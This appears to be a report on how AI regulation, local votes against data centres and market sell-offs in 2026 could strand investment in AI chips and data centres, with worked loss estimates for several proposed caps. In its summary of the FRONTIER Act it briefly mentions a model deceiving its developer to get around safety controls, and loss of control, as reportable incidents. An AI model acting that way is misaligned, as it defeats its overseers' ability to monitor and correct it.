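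The estimate also depends on the benchmark. Nvidia is such a large part of the S&P 500 that its own fall pulled the index down, so subtracting the index's fall removes some of the effect. An index without AI companies would be better. The falls at Nvidia, Intel and Micron also aren't three independent confirmations, because chip shares tend to move together on any day.

Several other events could have moved prices that Monday. Fighting in the Middle East pushed Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, close to $110 a barrel during the morning. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which sets borrowing costs across the economy, reached 5% for the first time since October 2023. Traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise two days later at 88%. Higher rates usually hurt neoclouds that depend on debt and companies whose profits lie far in the future.

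By the close these moves had mostly faded. Brent finished 1% higher, and the ten-year yield was 4.98%, up from 4.96% on Friday. For that change in yields to explain Nvidia's abnormal return, its shares would have to fall more than 1% for every 0.01 percentage point rise in the yield. Investors had mostly come to expect the rate rise the previous week, after inflation figures were published. The rise in software shares is also hard to explain by oil or bond yields. Investors had sold those shares for fear that AI would replace the companies' products, and slower AI would give the companies more time.

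News about particular companies is a more serious problem. In an interview published that Saturday, Altman said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public. That would delay SoftBank's chance to cash out its stake, so SoftBank's 10.7% fall reflects this news as well as the proposal. Trump's rejection also reached investors on Monday, so closing prices reflect both the proposal and the first sign that the government would not enforce it. Prices might have fallen further if he had welcomed the proposal.

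The pattern across companies is decent evidence that investors took the call seriously and expected chip sellers to lose the most. It does not show how much a strict rule would cost. The abnormal return reflects the change in the chance of a slowdown multiplied by the loss if one happened, and one price is not enough to separate the two. A 2.5% fall could come from a 5-percentage-point rise in the chance of a slowdown that would halve Nvidia's value, or from a 25-point rise in the chance of one that would cut it by 10%.

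Studies of many events, or of rules that clearly took effect, avoid some of these problems. Measuring returns across many companies and dates averages out the effects of any one day's oil prices and bond yields. Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and colleagues (2024) examined American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls. The suppliers' negative abnormal returns added up to about $130 billion in lost market value.

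Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues studied Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT and found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse than less exposed ones during the ban. These were businesses that might use AI, not ones that build it. The gap is surprisingly large for a ban of about four weeks. Investors may have feared a longer ban, or the exposed companies may have differed in other ways.

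### Does the size of the investment prevent strict rules?

Investors who doubt that AI assets will become stranded often argue that governments will not dare to strand them. Spending on AI supports share prices, pension savings and construction jobs. Olson describes AI as one of the few reliable sources of economic growth in 2026, and the prospect of a slowdown caused markets around the world to dip. A politician who votes for a strict limit risks being blamed for a much larger fall.

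Companies can also use their money to fight rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how the industry resisted it. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic opposed an early version and later wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Several leading Democrats criticised the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

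This shows that the industry can win, but it is weaker evidence that the industry's power grows with its investment. The veto came when yearly AI spending was about a third of its present level. A year later, when spending was much higher, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Some industry money also goes to the other side, including $20 million that Anthropic gave in early 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

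The race with China probably has more influence on the White House than lobbying does, and it was Trump's main reason for dismissing a slowdown. Anthropic has made a similar case, writing that democracies must lead in AI and that their lead rests largely on compute. Amodei thinks companies can slow down without giving up the American lead. Lifland replies that the lead is far too short for the slowdown he considers necessary, so he wants a deal with China. The China argument has little to do with how much money is at stake, because a government that feared falling behind a rival would resist limits even if AI were cheap to develop.

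Some of the opposition in September came from people who distrusted the big investors. Olson reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have pointed out that a slowdown agreed by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares, and many people expected it to seek a valuation of about $2 trillion, so its warnings looked self-interested to its critics. Large investments can therefore hinder regulation even when their owners ask for it.

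Once a developer's shares trade publicly, its owners may also resist a slowdown. Chuck Carlson, chief executive of Horizon Investment Services, told Reuters that shareholders would demand continued growth from OpenAI and Anthropic. Early evidence is mildly against his view. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. But the shares had fallen below their issue price the week before, and these steps cost Anthropic little. Investors may be much less tolerant of a limit that reduces sales.

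### What a market crash would change

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made an argument that points the other way. In *Bubble Politics*, he argues that AI investment depends on political favour more than most investment does. Governments have eased permits for power and buildings, taken a lenient view of copyright and promoted AI as a national priority, justifying this with promises of growth and strategic advantage. If share prices collapsed, environmentalists, copyright owners, trade unions and critics of big technology companies could say the promises were false, and the support could disappear quickly.

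The stranding formula can represent both arguments. Suppose the chance of a strict rule falls steadily from 40% when almost nothing is at stake to zero when $10 trillion is, because owners with more to lose fight harder. With $8 trillion at stake, the chance is 8% and the expected loss is $640 billion. If a crash halves the stake to $4 trillion, the chance rises to 24% and the expected loss to $960 billion. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a risk for investors. A crash would make a strict rule more likely, and a portfolio that could survive either one might not survive both.

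The historical evidence for this is mixed. The accounting scandals that followed the dotcom crash led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the banking crisis of 2008 led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Lawmakers regulated what the public blamed for the losses, company accounts in the first case and banks in the second. They did not restrict the internet, though internet shares had fallen furthest. The coal bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016 fit Leicht's argument worst. The weakened coal industry won political sympathy, and in 2019 the Trump administration repealed the main federal plan to limit emissions from power stations.

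Leicht also expects a crash to weaken the case for safety rules in particular. Warnings about catastrophic risk rest on the belief that AI will become much more powerful soon, and many policymakers would take a crash as proof that it won't. The people who gave the warnings would lose credibility along with the companies. He expects populist measures, driven by anger about jobs and large technology companies, to gain support instead. These might strand data centres without restricting the training of dangerous models, especially as he thinks core frontier development would survive a crash because investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years.

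A backlash of that kind can come before a crash. Some American voters opposed new data centres in November 2026, while AI spending was still rising.

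## Votes against new data centres in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters sided with limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). AI shares fell sharply two days later, during a longer sell-off, and many reports linked the fall to the votes. The votes have so far done little damage to existing assets, and they probably explain only a small part of the sell-off.

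### What voters and states approved

Voters approved 27 limits on data centres and defeated 13 proposals that would have helped or endorsed them. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

| Limit approved on 3 November | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
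| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |

Some of the partial bans allow only narrow exceptions, while others stop only large data centres. In Grove City, voters must approve any project that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or need over 500,000 gallons of water daily. In Janesville, voters must approve any project costing more than $450 million on one former car-industry site.

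Voters had backed limits on data centres in all six local contests held earlier in the year. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, which already had a large project, voted by about two to one to restrict future data centres (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, Monterey Park, California, banned them permanently with 88% of the vote. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on two more measures in December, and Mandan, North Dakota, on one.

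Statewide limits have mostly come from governors and agencies. In July, New York's governor imposed a pause of up to a year on new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. Oregon has stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centres until July 2027. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. By July, legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict data centres.

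In Texas, such a pause ended within eight weeks. On 21 September Governor Greg Abbott, who was running for re-election, ordered the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data centres until other agencies had finished their reviews. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a "scam" and predicted that he would lift it after the election. She won, and the regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Hinojosa wants a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections for communities and household bills.

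*Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) reports that the governors-elect of Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas also campaigned on stopping or pausing construction, and that those of New York and Oregon promised to extend existing pauses. These states hold about 40% of the country's pending data-centre capacity.

### Why people voted for limits

AI safety was at most a minor motive for these votes. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes concern about electricity bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years. Supporters of the Monterey Park ban said it would protect air, drinking water, public health and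 utility rates.

Polls from before the election fit these accounts. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area in May, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that the share of people who thought data centres were bad for the environment and energy costs had risen since January, though many were still unsure. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* reported that beliefs about AI and party loyalty had little effect on these views.

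The limits that Bonatesta describes also cover land, electricity, water and money, and none restricts what the computers may do. A town that bans data centres because of its electricity bills will refuse one that stores hospital records as well as one that trains frontier models. The owner of a blocked site therefore can't get around the ban by switching to another kind of computing, as the owner of a training site might under a safety rule. But the developer can build the same data centre in another county, which a national safety rule might not allow.

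### Finished sites, building sites and plans

A ban on new construction can make a finished data centre more valuable, because its owner already has the permits and power connection that competitors can no longer get. This happens only if the ban outlasts the construction already under way and tenants cannot easily rent elsewhere.

Singapore met both conditions. Its government paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 until 2022. In 2023 the property firm CBRE found that less than 2% of Singapore's data-centre space was vacant and a mid-sized tenant paid $300 to $450 a month per kilowatt, more than twice the rate in Chicago. Land and power are expensive in Singapore anyway, so the pause explains only part of the difference. Many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead.

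The American limits don't yet meet either condition. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), published two days before the election, estimated that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity due in the 20 largest states in 2027 was already under construction. New supply will therefore keep arriving for at least a year, and most towns with a ban have neighbours without one. It is too early for the November votes to affect rents, because most tenants are on multi-year leases.

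Share prices before the election showed no sign that investors valued existing data centres more because new ones might be blocked. Shares in Digital Realty and Equinix, which own many finished data centres, were among those that fell on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026). Investors were worried about financing and the pace of expansion. If they expect demand for computing to weaken, existing data centres lose value even if no new ones can be built.

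Building sites are safe if they already have every permit they need. A site that still needs an air permit for its generators may have to stop, and the developer pays interest while it waits. Suppose a developer has spent $2 billion on a half-built campus when a state freezes permits for a year. At 6.5%, roughly what bondholders charged for Meta's Louisiana site, the delay costs $130 million. At 15%, the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds in October, it costs $300 million. The same freeze therefore costs a neocloud more than twice as much as a developer with a hyperscaler's credit.

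Planned data centres are the most exposed, because they need the most approvals. Their developers hold land, a place in the queue for a grid connection, and orders for equipment. After a ban, land bought at a data-centre price may be worth only its farming value, and the place in the queue is usually useless at another site. Chips, transformers and generators can be used elsewhere, and developers should lose little on them while they are scarce. The likely loss is therefore much smaller than the project's advertised cost.

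Few cancellations can yet be traced to local bans. Barkin and colleagues estimated in September that about 20 GW of planned capacity lay in areas with local restrictions, but only 1.5 GW faced a delay. Most projects in those areas were legally protected or did not need the affected approval until after the pause ended. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW expected to open in 2027. Statewide orders have more effect. New York's held up $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

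The 40% of pending capacity in states whose new governors want a pause is a poor guide to future losses, because much of it would never have opened. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the energy research firm Rystad Energy counts 300 GW of announced projects for 2027 to 2030 but expects only 121 GW to be built. The average project was therefore worth much less than its owner advertised even before the election. Rystad also says that only 16% of that 121 GW still needs approval.

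The main uncertainty is Texas, which Barkin and colleagues expect to supply close to 30% of national additions in 2028. The legislature meets from January to the end of May 2027. Rystad estimates that a new pause lasting until rules take effect in September would delay about 3 GW, or 2.5% of the capacity it expects by 2030. That is a small share nationally but could be a serious loss for a developer with one large Texas project. A longer pause, or a permanent ban in several large states, would do far more damage.

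### The sell-off from October to December

Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October, when the company was worth about $5.7 trillion. By 20 November they had fallen 47.5%, according to Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9% over the same period, and the S&P 500 fell 11.6%.

The market for AI debt had weakened before the October peak. Companies issued $113 billion of AI debt worldwide in June but only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's figures. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's shares lost a quarter of their value in a week in mid-October. At that swap price, insuring against a CoreWeave default cost more than 10% of the insured sum each year.

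The day after the election, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose 3%, its best performance after a midterm since 1982. But on 5 November, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, Nvidia 9.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and the chipmaker AMD 17.3%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2–4%.

The Nasdaq fell 10% in the week beginning 16 November, its steepest weekly loss since 2020. On 17 November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, which the United States blacklisted later that month. Anthropic's shares began trading at a high price on 19 November and dropped 8.5% the next day. Reuters also reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting.

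*AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares rose 30% on 23 November, the day its board brought Huang back. AI shares kept recovering into December, until Semafor reported on 4 December that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq closed at 24,187. That was about 12% below its October record and almost the same as its close on 5 November. An hour before the close, Nvidia was down 8.1% and CoreWeave 12%.

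### How much of the fall came from rules

The timing of the falls puts a rough upper limit on the effect of the votes. The shares in the table use logarithms because successive percentage falls multiply rather than add.

| Trading days | Nvidia | Share of Nvidia's fall | Nasdaq | Share of Nasdaq's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −9.3% | 15% | −5.5% | 29% |
| 16–20 November | −23% | 41% | −10% | 53% |
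| All other days | −25% | 44% | −3.5% | 18% |
| 6 October to 20 November | −47.5% | 100% | −17.9% | 100% |

If the votes caused the whole fall on 5 November, they account for 29% of the Nasdaq's losses and 15% of Nvidia's. There are good reasons to think they caused much of that day's fall. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, so rising interest rates can't explain it, and the day's economic data were fairly good. Chip sellers' shares also fell much further than hyperscalers', as investors would expect if fewer new data centres were coming.

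But the main results were already public on 4 November, when shares rose. Thomas (2026) published the calculation behind the 40% figure that morning in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. The fall in the S&P 500 on 5 November only wiped out its gains since the election, and the estimated effect on the index over the two days is close to zero.

Investors may also have expected some of the election results, since Texas froze permits in September and polls had shown strong opposition to data centres for months. If so, that expectation caused some of October's fall. Overall, I estimate that the votes account for between a tenth and a quarter of the Nasdaq's fall, and a smaller share of Nvidia's.

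Credit best explains the case of CoreWeave, whose borrowing costs rose weeks before the election. Doubts about demand matter too. Ma (2026), in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*, quotes an economist who thinks companies are slow to see a payoff from AI and may become reluctant to pay for it. Anthropic's weak debut and OpenAI's missed targets gave investors reason to lower their valuations.

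The scandal explains much of Nvidia's worst week. Nvidia's shares rose 30% on the day Huang returned, almost exactly reversing a 23% fall. Croucher argues that one company's crisis cannot explain falls across the whole market, which is probably right for the Nasdaq. The scandal is also partly about regulation, because lawmakers angry that advanced Nvidia chips reached China may tighten export controls.

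Interest rates look more like a background pressure than a trigger. The ten-year yield rose from 4.84% on 5 November to 5.08% on 2 December, which makes borrowing harder for neoclouds. But AI shares rose on 1 December with the yield above 5%, and fell on 4 December as it eased to 5.01%. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), so the losses were concentrated in AI.

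Safety rules caused almost none of the sell-off. No government imposed any in these two months, and the limits that voters approved were for other purposes.

### Who pays for a power line that nobody uses

Before a large data centre opens, the local electricity company may have to build a substation, new lines and sometimes a power plant. State regulators usually let it recover this spending, plus a return, through customers' bills over several decades. The data centre pays much of the cost if it opens. Otherwise, regulators can make the company's shareholders absorb the loss, but they often spread the cost over the remaining customers.

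Suppose an electricity company spends $300 million connecting a data centre and recovers $30 million a year through bills. If the data centre never opens and the company has a million other customers, each pays an extra $30 a year. These payments compensate the company, so C in the stranding formula is large and the company's own loss is small. Households bear the loss, although they had no say in the investment.

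Ohio has a rule to prevent this. In July 2025 its utilities commission approved special terms for new data centres above 25 megawatts in the area served by the electricity company AEP Ohio. For up to twelve years, including a four-year period to build up demand, they must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. They must also prove that they can afford this and pay an exit fee if they cancel.

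Requests for connections in AEP Ohio's area then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the missing projects were probably speculative, since a developer with a firm tenant has less reason to fear a minimum payment. The 57% drop is close to the 60% of announced national capacity that Rystad does not expect to open by 2030. Rystad also thinks long-term financial commitments may affect speculative projects more than temporary moratoriums do.

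The Ohio terms could make a building ban more expensive for developers. If voters block a project after its developer has signed up for power, the developer may owe the exit fee on top of its losses on land and deposits, unless the contract waives the fee when the law changes. Other customers still bear some of the risk, because a data centre can leave after twelve years and the utility may need decades more to recover the cost of the lines built for it.

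## Legal caps on training and capability

The limits that voters approved in November 2026 restrict where companies can build data centres, while a legal cap on AI development would restrict what companies do with their chips, wherever the chips are. A training cap limits the compute that a developer may use to train a model. A capability limit restricts how capable a model may be, regardless of the compute used to train it.

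No government appears to have capped training or capability across the whole industry. Existing laws use compute only to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers), and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Members of Congress, OpenAI and a group of safety researchers have proposed going further. Their proposals differ greatly in how much they would let companies use the chips they already own.

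### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. According to the AI policy newsletter Policy Gradients, an earlier version from July 2026 already gave the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to report critical incidents, which a summary from Trahan's office defines to include the theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.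 Under a law like this, companies could use their chips for any work until the government issued an emergency order. The order would apply to one model, so the risk to investors is a repeat of the Fable shutdown.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A developer could still train the model and keep its servers running older ones during the review, so the loss would fall on the value of the new model's weights. If a model's income halves every six months because rivals catch up, a three-month review costs 29% of that income when rivals release freely. American rivals would face the same reviews, so the actual loss would probably be smaller, and foreign developers would gain most from the delay.

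The SAFE AI Act would affect chips most directly. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the developer used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for some of the harm their models cause. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

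The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Compute is the most obvious input, so CAISI could cap training without a new law. Investors cannot yet tell how strict such a cap would be, because nobody has set the bounds.

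CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would restrict some inference as well as training, because a developer that uses thousands of AI agents to write code and run experiments is running inference on finished models.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this its biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The delay would benefit chip owners, because chips that lose their value evenly over five years would already have lost 30% of it by then. The emergency power would start almost immediately, so it would not give owners this protection.

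In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and he could veto any of the three bills. But the White House has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. A federal cap in 2027 still looks unlikely, though investors would probably be wrong to put its chance at zero.

### OpenAI's limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people should stay in control as AI improves, that the limits should evolve, and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI labs to agree on the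 limits.

The education-technology researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that a limit which rises whenever developers have good enough safeguards is not permanent. Investors would probably prefer it to a permanent limit because it delays income but does not forbid it. But if the safeguards took ten years to develop, the delay would be little better than a ban for anyone who owns chips today.

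OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, an idea its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out in November. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Suppose it gives probability p to the fragment that actually comes next. The loss L is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, and perplexity is a simple function of it:

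perplexity = e^L

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity means better prediction and usually a more capable model.

A limit on perplexity indirectly limits training compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, cutting the loss by 5% takes about 2.8 times as much compute, so a small change in the permitted perplexity would greatly change the number of chips a developer could use. Later research has refined the relationship, so the multiple is only a rough guide.

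Better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed to reach the limit. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute required to reach a given perplexity had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer held to a fixed capability limit for two years would end up needing only an eighth of its initial pretraining compute and would have to find other uses for the rest.

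Developers would probably find ways around a cap on pretraining loss quickly. After pretraining, they improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This does not change the pretrained model's loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. He nonetheless published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures.

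In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He compared models whose weights anyone can download on an index that combines many ability tests. Models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

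Chip owners would therefore lose little. Much of reinforcement learning consists of a model generating answers, which ordinary AI chips do well, so developers could move chips to it without waiting for new customers. Kaplan worries that developers could avoid the limit this way, but the shift would also protect the value of the hardware. Pachocki's proposal leaves room for measurements other than perplexity, and a limit that also covered reinforcement learning would slow AI more and strand more chips.

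A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a fixed cap on training compute, because investors can roughly forecast how fast it will tighten. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of the AI evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. As algorithms improve, a perplexity limit allows less compute without the regulator changing it. Each time a regulator lowered a compute cap to keep up with better algorithms, owners who had built up to the old level would suffer another shock.

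### A treaty with a low ceiling

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement that the United States and China would lead. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need supervision. Signatories would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

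Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022, twenty times the proposed ceiling. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the ceiling in 29 days. Renting them at $2.50 an hour per chip would cost about $1.7 million. The ceiling would therefore ban every frontier training run, and a university could afford the largest run still allowed.

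Any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to operate in a facility monitored by inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training ceiling, so a developer could not easily evade the ban with small hidden clusters. Chips in monitored facilities could keep running existing models and doing other permitted work. An owner with chips in many small buildings might have to move them, leaving those buildings without tenants.

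The treaty would make some model weights more valuable. If nobody could train a better model, the best models on the day the treaty took effect would keep their lead and their customers for much longer, so the stranded value of their weights would be negative. A developer that had a weak model on sale and had ordered chips for its next one would not share in this gain.

A cap that stopped models from improving could keep chip prices down for longer than a milder rule would. Part of the growth in demand for compute comes from models learning to do new things, so demand would grow more slowly, and the market would take longer to absorb the chips that had moved out of training.

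Governments could also enforce a cap through the chips themselves. The Bennett School's *Aim policies at ‘hardware’ to ensure AI safety, say experts* (2024) describes a report in which nineteen researchers suggested limiting how many other chips each AI chip can connect to, requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, and remotely disabling chips in extreme circumstances. The researchers called these ideas exploratory. A limit on connections would restrict large training runs most, though it could also reduce a chip's value for running the largest models, which are spread across many linked chips.

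| Proposal | What it would restrict | What chips could still do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model that poses an imminent catastrophe | Everything else |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | Training, internal work, running approved models |
| SAFE AI Act | Unsafe models; possibly growth in capability, inputs and automated research | Running approved models, and any training within the bounds |
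| OpenAI's limits | Models beyond an agreed level, without adequate safeguards | Other training, and running existing models |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, some research and unmonitored clusters | Running existing models and small training runs, mostly under supervision |

### How developers divide their compute

The loss from any of these rules depends on how much compute is used for the work the rule would stop. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $2 billion on inference and $5 billion on research compute. Final training runs for released models probably accounted for around a tenth of the research compute spending.

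By those figures, about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending went to final training runs, 64% to experiments and other research, and 29% to inference. A rule that stopped only the largest final runs would therefore affect a small share of a developer's chips, while one that stopped frontier research would affect most of them.

The estimate covers one company two years ago. Inference has probably taken a larger share since then, because the leading developers have many more paying customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has started to publish measures of how it allocates compute, how much AI research AI performs, and how well staff oversee AI agents. The company expects these numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing the frontier. A figure from before a rule takes effect may therefore be a poor guide to the share of compute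 the rule would stop.

### A worked estimate of the loss

The share of an owner's value that a cap destroys, before any compensation, can be estimated from three numbers:

share lost = 1 − (1 − s(1 − r))(1 − d)

Here s is the share of the owner's compute doing work that the rule bars, r is the fraction of that compute that switches to permitted work, and d is the fall in the rental price of compute. Barred compute that does not switch is s(1 − r) of the total and earns nothing, while the rest earns the lower price.

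Suppose a rule bars 60% of a site's work, half of the affected chips are moved to other work, and the rental price falls by 20%. The site keeps 70% of its chips busy at 80% of the old price, so it retains 56% of its value and loses 44%. If all the affected chips were moved to other work and the price still fell by 20%, the loss would be 20%.

A hypothetical $10 billion site has $6.5 billion of chips, which the owner writes off evenly over five years, and $3.5 billion of buildings and power supply, written off over fifteen. A rule that destroys 44% of the site's value would cost the owner about $3.7 billion after one year, when the site is worth $8.5 billion, and about $1.7 billion after four years, when it is worth $3.9 billion. If the chips really last three years, those losses fall to about $3.3 billion and $1.1 billion.

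The illustration assumes that the value in the accounts equals what the site would have earned, that the owner buys no new chips, and that the rule affects buildings and chips equally. It also ignores running costs, so it understates the loss. If electricity and staff cost a fifth of the site's revenue, a 20% fall in price cuts the owner's profit by 25%, and the 44% loss becomes about 48%.

The weakest assumption is that r and d are independent, because a higher r pushes the price down further. Let w be the share of the whole world's AI compute that the rule bars. If a 1% fall in price raises demand by 1%, as in one of the cases in the discussion of the carbon bubble, the fall in price is:

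d = wr ÷ (1 − w(1 − r))

If half of the barred chips find permitted work (r = 0.5), a 20% fall in price corresponds to a rule that bars a third of the world's AI compute. If all of them did, the price would fall by 33%, and so would the site's value. Redeployment helps an individual owner much more than it helps owners as a group. Under this demand assumption, customers spend the same total on permitted work however many chips do it, so the industry's loss equals w, the share of compute that is barred.

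The first row of the table keeps the figures from the illustration, and the other rows replace s with the shares from OpenAI's 2024 spending. The table assumes that the leading developers use half of the world's AI compute and all divide it as OpenAI did, so w is half of s.

| Case | s | r | d | Share lost | Cost after one year | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 60% | 50% | 20% | 44% | $3.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
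| Cap on final training runs only | 7% | 50% | 2% | 5% | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Ban on all training and experiments | 71% | 50% | 22% | 50% | $4.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| The same ban, with full redeployment | 71% | 100% | 36% | 36% | $3.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| The same ban, at a site used only for inference | 0% | n/a | 22% | 22% | $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion |

The loss varies about ninefold depending on what is restricted, far more than it would from any plausible error in how fast chips age. MIRI's treaty would come close to banning all training and experiments. OpenAI's limits would probably cost owners less than a cap on final runs, because developers could switch chips to reinforcement learning. Losses under the SAFE AI Act could fall almost anywhere in the range, depending on the bounds CAISI required.

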